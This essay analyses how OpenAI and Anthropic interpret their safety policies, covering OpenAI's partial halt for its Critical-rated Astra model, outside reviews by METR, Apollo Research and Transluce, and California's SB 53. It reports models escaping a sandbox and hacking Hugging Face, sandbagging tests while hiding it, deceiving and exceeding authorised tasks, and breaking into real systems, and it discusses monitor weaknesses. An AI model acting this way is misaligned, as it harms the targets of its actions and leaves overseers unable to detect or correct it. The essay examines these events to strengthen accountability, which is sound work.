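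The August slowdown was a partial halt. It relied on a new reading, which OpenAI never stated, that the company may keep developing a Critical model wherever its new controls are in place. This may be a better rule than a complete stop, since it focuses on the work that could cause harm, but it isn't the natural meaning of the sentence OpenAI wrote. Outsiders can't establish that OpenAI broke the clause, because they don't know when the company finished its standard. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing that date, along with the parts of the standard that wouldn't help an attacker.

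### What the slowdown really cost

On 18 August OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Much of that expense and delay is weak evidence of how OpenAI reads its policy, because the Hugging Face incident had already given it reasons to slow down. Its models had just hacked another firm, so it had to fix its test environments whatever its policy required. It also had a legal problem, since state attorneys general had written to it about the incident three days before the Astra announcement.

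OpenAI's own explanations allow a rough separation:

| Cost | What prompted it | Is it a cost of the Critical rating? |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks without some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face incident | Mostly not |
| The largest planned run, on hold until 28 August | Both, in OpenAI's account | Partly |
| Monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools | Mainly the incident | Mostly not |
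| Monitoring for all other work in which Astra used tools | The possible Critical rating | Yes |
| Astra work on pause until it met the strictest controls | The possible Critical rating | Yes |
| Limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at launch | The Critical rating | Yes |

OpenAI said on 1 September that the two-week pause, the most impressive-sounding of its sacrifices, came "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" and was meant to harden its training systems. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also linked the slowdown to a model that had escaped its sandbox. OpenAI gave no start or end date for the pause, so some of it may have come before anyone suspected that Astra was Critical. The large run was for *future* versions of Astra, so holding it back didn't necessarily delay the version that OpenAI was about to sell.

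The remaining cost is still substantial. Besides monitoring its own work with Astra, OpenAI extended a similar system to customers' use of the model with tools. OpenAI can't sell the computing capacity it uses for monitoring, and that capacity was scarce. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan by 11 September, eight days after the launch. OpenAI also expected the safeguards to annoy some paying customers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported the company's warning that Astra might stop legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

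The decision may have hurt OpenAI less than it appeared to, because it was also good publicity. When OpenAI announced that Astra was possibly too dangerous to develop in the ordinary way, it also told potential customers that an unreleased product was exceptionally good at programming and hacking. The announcement that confirmed the rating included a perfect score on a test of writing exploits. There were political benefits too. The US government had been asking for caution since at least June, when the Trump administration wanted OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026). By August, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). A company that slows down voluntarily at such a time may hope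 to avoid a law that would force it to slow down more.

Other admissions by OpenAI have no such advertising value. OpenAI reported in the system card that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told the model to do badly on a test and hide that it was doing so, it usually succeeded, and OpenAI concluded that it would "likely be unable to catch it reliably" if a model tried this covertly. This was unwelcome news because OpenAI was releasing Astra that day with monitoring as one of its main safeguards.

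### A strict rating with a lenient consequence

The best evidence of OpenAI's good faith is that it could have avoided the Critical rating. The definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's experts had seen Astra break into a hardened browser and take control of a hardened operating system. But the first browser attack came after 29 hours and worked on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, Astra solved 86 of 226 problems involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular observed no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", and Astra solved none of the seven hardest problems.

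OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, one day after reaching that conclusion and before it could have known how long the extra work would take. This reading went against its interest, since a company looking for an excuse could have kept Astra at High on the same evidence and asked for more tests. The confirmation on 1 September went against its interest much less, because by then OpenAI had judged the safeguards sufficient and was two days from launch.

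The credit doesn't extend to OpenAI's reading of "halt", which saved it money. The two decisions are also connected, because a Critical rating is far easier to accept if it means pausing some work for a few weeks than if it means stopping altogether. Holden Karnofsky described the opposite problem at Anthropic, where the prospect of a full pause put pressure on the company to rate its models below the threshold. OpenAI's lenient reading may therefore have made the company more honest about the rating, but outsiders should expect another partial halt at the next Critical model.

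OpenAI also kept to a reading that had earlier worked in its favour. In September it wrote that, "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously", the framework required safeguards even for internal deployment. These were the same two conditions it had relied on for GPT-5.3-Codex, and it accepted the requirement when Astra met both. This modestly supports the view that OpenAI meant what it wrote in February, but after the Hugging Face incident it could hardly have claimed that its best models lacked autonomy.

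### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

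This delay is in some ways better evidence than the August slowdown. The model was nearly ready, with a release planned for October, and the reason was unflattering. Customers may be attracted to a model described as too good at hacking, but they will not be attracted to one that does things they told it not to do. The news also came out through a newspaper, although the timing was convenient for OpenAI because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

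The delay cost OpenAI less than losing a whole product would have, because customers could still use the original Astra. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap was short.

It is unclear whether the delay reflects a reading of the Preparedness Framework, because Jain didn't say what "the bar" was or whether the framework required OpenAI to meet it. The delay does show that OpenAI was willing to withhold a finished or nearly finished model after bad test results. That makes it somewhat more believable that OpenAI would also have held back the original Astra if its safeguards had failed, but it doesn't clarify what "halt" or "specified" means.

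Siddiqui also reported that in September Sam Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. Support for a joint pause would be weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than a delay it imposes on itself, because OpenAI would lose far less if its competitors paused too.

### Anthropic's admissions in 2024

A developer can also interpret its policy against its interest by admitting that it fell short. Anthropic did this in October 2024, when it reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Besides the late round of tests and the replaced placeholder tests, it identified evaluations in which the model might have performed slightly better with standard techniques, such as reasoning step by step before answering.

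The late tests were the least important of these lapses. The weak evaluations mattered more, because a test that understates a model's abilities can make the model look safely below a threshold, though Anthropic concluded that its models were still far enough below the thresholds. The replaced tests are the most useful case for judging how Anthropic reads its rules, because it could have argued that the ambiguous text allowed the change but counted it as a shortfall. Sixteen months later, OpenAI found an ambiguity in its own policy and concluded that the rule didn't apply to GPT-5.3-Codex.

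That comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because Anthropic had little to lose by its admission. The admission delayed no release, and California's SB 53 did not yet exist. By February 2026, the state could have used an admission from OpenAI as evidence in a case against the company.

The admissions were still informative because outsiders would probably never have discovered these lapses. By contrast, OpenAI couldn't have kept the July incident entirely to itself, because Hugging Face knew that someone had attacked it. Anthropic's review showed that someone there had compared the company's conduct with its policy line by line, and that management was willing to publish the result.

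This small admission is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would disclose a serious breach. A company can easily look honest by admitting small problems while staying quiet about larger ones. When Anthropic narrowed its rule on insider theft seven months later, it did not say whether it had been meeting the old rule. If it had not, admitting so could have hurt the company.

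## How much does independent input add?

Outsiders learned about Anthropic's lapses in 2024 because Anthropic chose to describe them. A reviewer with access to the company's test records could have found the lapses without that disclosure. The other four signals depend on what the developer does or publishes, so an outsider's opinion should be harder to fake than they are. How much the opinion helps depends on the question the outsider answers.

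### Testing, risk review and compliance review

Outsiders can do three quite different jobs for a developer. Larch could hire someone for each:

| Job | Question | What Larch's outsider does |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | What can the model do? | Gives the model to thirty students and counts how many finish the laboratory tasks |
| Risk review | Is the developer's argument about risk any good? | Reads Larch's case that the hospital trial was safe and looks for gaps |
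| Compliance review | Did the developer do what its policy says? | Decides whether lending the model to forty hospital researchers was deployment |

Larch could have broken its promise even if its model is harmless and its argument is sound. Of the three outsiders, only the compliance reviewer has to decide what "deploy" means.

Of the jobs outsiders can do, developers talk most about testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of the company's models that confirm, or add evidence to, its claims about dangerous abilities and safeguards. Outside testers assessed GPT-5.3-Codex in this way, and much of what the public knows about that model's autonomy comes from their results. But the Midas Project's complaint also depended on whether OpenAI's rule covered models without long-range autonomy, and testing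 a model can't determine that.

Testers also work on the developer's terms. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the more basic objection that outsiders have usually tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and a tester who sees only the model can't check those.

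### METR's review of October 2026

METR has been reviewing Anthropic's arguments about risk since October 2025. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. A year later, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a much longer version of that argument for newer models.

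Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds the argument from eight claims. One, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they probably couldn't do serious harm without people noticing. Another, about what the models are inclined to do, is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely. Others are about safeguards, such as the claim that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if some kinds of misalignment occurred.

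The three METR reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from this source was low as of July 2026. They based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that the methods in use would have detected a higher risk.

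This is a much weaker endorsement than "METR agrees that the risk is low" suggests. METR's agreement is reassuring for now, but it rests largely on the current model's lack of strong covert capabilities, so it is little evidence for the rest of Anthropic's argument. Each more capable model will remove some of the support for METR's agreement, and if the next one has strong covert capabilities, Anthropic will need the parts of its argument that METR found unconvincing.

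Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report. That version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would have overestimated the monitoring. Checking a developer's published reasons can't reveal such mistakes, so catching them is one of the clearest benefits of having an outsider read the full text.

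Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. METR reported that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but did not change METR's conclusions. The review was published with the harsh passages included, which is decent evidence that Anthropic did not abuse its power in this case.

### A second review, with more access

In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They have company hardware, workspace, and access to nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

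The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

A risk reviewer comes close to interpreting the policy itself when judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR and Anthropic might disagree about how much AI was speeding up research, or about how much of a speedup should count as crossing the threshold. Only the second would be a disagreement about what the threshold means, and readers can't easily tell which kind of disagreement it is because most of the important evidence is secret.

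METR explained the secrecy in a companion piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

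So outsiders get METR's verdict without most of its reasons. They have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR is competent and candid. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain. Another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

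Anthropic introduced external review of its risk reports in version 3.0 of its policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) contains detailed rules, some of which the company has since revised.

Anthropic itself decides whether a report meets the two conditions for a mandatory outside review, which are significant redactions and a model past the threshold for automating AI research. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges the redactions, and the company judges whether the model has passed the threshold. If it wrongly concludes that the model has not, it also has no duty to let an outsider check that conclusion. Anthropic has invited METR to review its reports several times without being required to, but it could stop.

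Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with its board and the Trust. The reviewers must know how tests of dangerous abilities can mislead, and they must have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers and their managers can have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers and their managers also must not be related to, live with or be romantically involved with anyone at Anthropic.

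The reviewers receive the report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. They must not disclose confidential details, such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. These terms are better than METR's in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review.

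The timing is less good because, by default, reviewers comment on a decision that management has already made. They may receive a report up to a week after it goes to the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic wrote that it would try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report, and might later require this.

Anthropic asks reviewers whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is strong, where they disagree with its key claims, how the company could reduce the risks further, and whether the redactions are reasonable. It doesn't ask whether it has interpreted its policy correctly, though these rules don't prevent reviewers from commenting on that.

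### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

| Assessor | Task | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitor and debug training by analysing what happens inside a model | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
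| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a stress test of its monitoring planned later | An assessment of alignment, then one of monitoring |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Judge how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture problems such as deception | One report, covering released models only |

The assessors get some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, which can include source code, training data, unfinished models, and conversations with staff, depending on the task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. It can ask for more access during that time, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

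Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but argued that the pilot falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give embedded evaluators the access of an employee. Transluce itself wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to that level. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

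If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, or go to the committee directly. This right is valuable because the committee can reverse decisions by OpenAI's leadership. The committee will also receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded staff, and it can screen them for conflicts, security and confidentiality. Screening is reasonable for people who will see secret models, but it gives the company some influence over who examines it.

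The publication rules allow criticism but may prevent the evidence for it from being published. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

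None of the four is tasked with interpreting the Preparedness Framework or judging whether OpenAI has followed it. Their work could still help establish the facts in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, since Apollo will look at whether models tried to subvert controls during internal use. It would not settle what the words "in conjunction with" mean.

### Does anyone review compliance?

Anthropic says it will commission a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". The review is supposed to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that a risk report reached the board but would not say whether Anthropic had applied a threshold correctly. Anthropic did not promise to publish the result, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a completed review.

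Even a procedural reviewer would sometimes have to interpret the policy. The dispute over whether Anthropic was late with its discussion of Claude Mythos Preview depended on when the company determined that the model fell under the rule. A reviewer with access to e-mails and meeting notes could look for that date, but would have to decide what counts as a determination if several people reached the same view in different weeks.

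In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader pledge, writing that embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" (passage quoted in full in Gyges (2026), *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). That could include compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, but METR's reviews in October and November were about risk and the pace of AI research. Google also took part in outside review, as one of four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but that pilot was about the danger from AI agents used inside the companies.

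The most developed proposal for filling this gap is *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Aidan Homewood and colleagues (2025), who suggest that an independent party assess whether a developer complies with its own safety policy. They expect such reviews to make developers follow their policies more closely and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also work through practical choices, such as who does the review, what evidence the reviewer may consider, when it happens, how much becomes public and how the findings affect release decisions. For each choice they describe a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version, so a company could start small.

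Homewood and colleagues acknowledge three main drawbacks of outside reviews. Giving outsiders access creates security risks, the reviews cost money, and a bad result can damage a company's reputation. They think practices from other industries can reduce all three. The security objection has also weakened since 2025, because Anthropic and OpenAI now let outsiders work with some of their most sensitive systems. A compliance reviewer would often need less access, mainly to internal reports, minutes and dates.

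The harm to a company's reputation is harder to dismiss. A review is meant to cause some embarrassment, since a company that fears a bad result has a reason to follow its policy. But the company also has a reason to write a policy too vague to violate, as Manning's argument about vague regulations would predict. A reviewer who finds only the words "sufficiently minimize" can check little more than whether somebody wrote a report and somebody else approved it.

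A good compliance reviewer would therefore have to state which reading of an unclear passage it used, and whether the result would change under the other reading. It should also ask for the drafting notes. With that access, a reviewer could settle several questions that outsiders have had to leave open:

- What did OpenAI's staff write in 2025 about whether the misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy?
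- Did Anthropic meet its old rule on insider theft on 13 May 2025, the day before it relaxed the rule?
- On what date did OpenAI finish specifying the safeguards and security standards for a Critical model?

The answers could be a sentence, a yes or no, and a date. Publishing them would reveal very little to a competitor or an attacker.

### Scorecards

Several outside groups grade developers without special access. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade companies in six areas, including their safety policies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

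SaferAI, a French nonprofit, grades the policies themselves. In late 2025 it assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A low score means that a policy omits things SaferAI considers good practice. It doesn't measure whether the company interprets its policy honestly, and a company could follow a low-scoring policy exactly.

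Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores disclosure item by item. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero on explaining how it acquires training data, although the company had named public information, material from partners, and data from users and human trainers as sources. This is a useful check on whether a company's statement answers the question. But the question comes from Stanford, not from the company's safety policy.

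Studies of whether companies kept their promises come closer to judging interpretation. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on eight promises the companies made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

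To produce these scores, the researchers had to interpret each loosely worded promise as a list of things a company should have done. Because they had no model to release, their interpretation was more disinterested than a developer's. However, they could score only what companies had disclosed. A firm with excellent security that says nothing about it gets zero, so the result for model weights may partly reflect a lack of disclosure. Outsiders could apply the same method to a safety policy by writing the checklist before a disputed release and inviting the developer to object to it.

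### A test of independence

An outsider who reads that "independent experts" support a developer should first ask who chose them. So far, developers have chosen them. Anthropic at least publishes its criteria and consults its board and the Trust. Its August risk report also included Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. That review may have caught some errors, but it is not independent in any useful sense.

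Independence also depends on who pays. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thought its role looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI, but he also relayed a report that Goodfire had turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which a firm desperate for OpenAI's approval wouldn't do.

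Reviewers can also depend on a developer in ways that don't involve money. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too small and too close to the company, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

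He is right about authority, and the social ties are a fair concern. But he wrote in September, before METR published its two most critical findings about the August risk report. A reviewer's closeness to a developer should also affect how outsiders read its review. Suppose a friendly reviewer endorses 95% of Larch's good-faith readings and 85% of its self-serving ones. An endorsement should then raise an outsider's confidence in Larch's good faith from 50% to only about 53%, while a refusal should lower it to 25%. People who think METR is too fond of Anthropic should discount its agreement that risk is low and take its criticisms more seriously.

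A reviewer's access matters as much as its identity. Jurkovic and colleagues read one document, while METR's November team also had extensive internal data. Even preparing for a reviewer can help. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts to share with METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

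A developer that controls what reviewers publish can undo the benefit of independent input. If a reviewer agrees with six of Larch's readings and disagrees with four, and Larch vetoes three of the critical reviews, the public sees six endorsements and one objection. Larch then appears to be right 86% of the time instead of 60%, even though every published review is honest. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control of this kind because they were worried about trade secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, but it would be hard to justify for a finding that the company had misread its policy.

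The right to disclose a redaction or a refusal removes much of the danger, because readers then know that something is missing. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have all negotiated some version of this right. An outsider should be wary of any review that doesn't mention the terms the reviewer worked under.

Reviewers' disagreement has changed documents, but there is no clear public case in which an outside reviewer's objection led one of the three developers to delay a release, reverse a determination or give up a reading of its policy. METR (2026) reviewed the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the company to bring the public text into line with the March version. After criticising the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected changes to that report too.

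Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Anthropic's next risk report, due by about February 2027, may show how much weight METR's doubt about the early warning threshold carries, because the company will have to take a position on its thresholds again with METR's objection on record.

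## Can a regulator or court overrule the developer's reading?

A California court can now overrule a developer's reading of its safety policy, whereas outside reviewers can only disagree with it. Since 1 January 2026, the state's SB 53 has required large AI developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a company that misreads its framework may be breaking the law.

This power is limited because only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, and because Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for the law to apply to, with fewer definite promises than their main safety policies.

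### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 places its main duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute, such a company must:

- publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks, and comply with it
- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days
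- publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model
- make no "materially false or misleading statement" about how it implements or complies with the framework

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the risks of internal use. Legislators left the substance to the company. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that September, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

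Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators lowered the fine and removed the audits to meet opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

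The fine is tiny for the companies it is meant to deter. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, a company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

### Honest mistakes

The developer interprets its framework first. If the Attorney General disagrees and sues, a judge decides what the framework means, and SB 53 does not require the judge to defer to the developer.

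A developer might still ask for deference, arguing that the legislature told it to write the framework because it understands the technology. But courts don't defer even to a federal agency when its reading defends its own past action, and a developer in court would usually be offering that kind of reading. The judge would do better to follow *Skidmore*, which gives a reading only as much weight as its persuasiveness earns.

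The ban on misleading statements has an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A statement has to meet both conditions, so the exception doesn't cover a sincere but careless statement or a plausible one that the company never believed.

The exception covers only statements. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no exception for honest mistakes. Suppose Larch's framework under SB 53 contains its promise not to deploy a dangerous model without robust safeguards. Larch lends the model to forty hospital researchers and announces that it has kept the promise. If the announcement matters enough to count as material, the law would treat it like this:

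| Larch's reading of "deploy" | The announcement | The trial itself |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | No violation | No violation |
| Wrong, but honest and reasonable | No violation, because of the exception | Violation |
| Wrong and unreasonable, though honest | Violation | Violation |
| Wrong, and Larch didn't believe it | Violation | Violation |

Larch's honesty could still reduce the penalty for the trial if the judge thought an honest mistake less severe.

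The exception would have a fair chance of protecting OpenAI's public claim that it had complied with the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, because a careful reader had found the disputed passage unclear long before. But it wouldn't help OpenAI against the more serious charge, that it used the model without safeguards its framework required. A court would also have to establish which document was OpenAI's framework in February, because the company didn't publish the one it now names until May. In its reply to Nolan at the time, OpenAI addressed what the Preparedness Framework meant and didn't dispute that the law covered it.

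Developers have less freedom with words that the state has defined, because they can't amend those definitions just before a launch. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. Whether Larch's trial counts as deployment would therefore depend on whether the researchers were mainly testing the model or mainly doing their own work. Google would have trouble fitting its "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro into this exclusion, because it gave the model to hundreds of millions of people. The state's definition controls when the law requires a report, but a company's framework may use "deploy" differently.

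### Changing the framework first

Larch could avoid the dispute by amending its framework before the trial. SB 53 allows this and requires a justification, but it sets no standard for a good one. A knowingly false justification might count as a misleading statement, but a weak one probably wouldn't.

The 30-day period creates a further problem, because Larch could change its framework on a Monday, start the trial on Tuesday, and publish the new text four weeks later. The Attorney General could reply that the law requires a company to publish the same framework it complies with, so the old text binds Larch until the new one is public. That is the better reading, because otherwise nobody outside the company could know which rules applied, but it isn't explicit in the statute.

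Amending the framework after the trial wouldn't help Larch, because the question would still be whether it had complied with the text in force at the time.

Anthropic changed its insider-theft rule shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. That change would have satisfied these requirements, because the company published the new text and its reasons at once. SB 53 makes it harder for a company to change a rule secretly just before a release, but the company can still change it openly.

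A company can attract less scrutiny by calling its new position a clarification rather than a change. If the framework always had this meaning, the company hasn't modified it and doesn't have to justify a modification. OpenAI took this approach when it explained the "intended meaning" of its rule in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. The Attorney General could argue that such a clarification was a material change, but would first have to prove what the old text meant.

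### Which of OpenAI's documents is binding?

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its SB 53 framework. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach to the most serious risks, including what it calls "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

The two documents describe dangerous abilities in similar terms. The second of three cyber tiers in the new document closely follows the old definition of High, and the third closely follows Critical. They differ in what happens when a model reaches one of these levels:

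| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| High in cybersecurity, or Tier 2 | Security controls, misuse safeguards before external deployment, and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | No safeguards specific to the tier |
| Critical in cybersecurity, or Tier 3 | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified Critical standards | No halt, and no safeguards specific to the tier |
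| General test for release | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The remaining risk is "acceptable", or further measures "sufficiently minimize" it |
| When a model's level is uncertain | No general rule for doubtful cases | OpenAI mentions having treated such models as over the threshold, but doesn't promise to do so again |

Since May, the second column has almost certainly been the binding one in California. SB 53 penalises a company that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", and OpenAI has publicly said which document is its framework.

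The Attorney General would have some arguments for considering the Preparedness Framework too. The statute defines a frontier AI framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to an appendix of the older one for details of how it approves releases. But a company that publishes one framework to comply with the law has a strong case that doing so didn't make all its other safety documents enforceable. A judge would more likely use the Preparedness Framework as evidence of what OpenAI considers an "acceptable" risk.

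The older document, the Preparedness Framework, may also matter because SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, and that ban isn't limited to the official framework. OpenAI might violate it by falsely announcing that it had followed the Preparedness Framework, but probably wouldn't by openly announcing that it had stopped.

The difference is large in practice. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, Nathan Calvin of Encode told Fortune (2026) that at least one of them appeared to meet the Critical definition, and asked whether OpenAI would have Critical safeguards in place before going further. That question is pressing under the Preparedness Framework, but under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI could answer that it had judged the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI promises to document why, including foreseeable conditions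 in which the justification might fail, but not to publish that record.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic made the same division five months earlier, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and other regulations, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as "our voluntary safety policy". Gallagher calls the compliance document significantly thinner because it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them.

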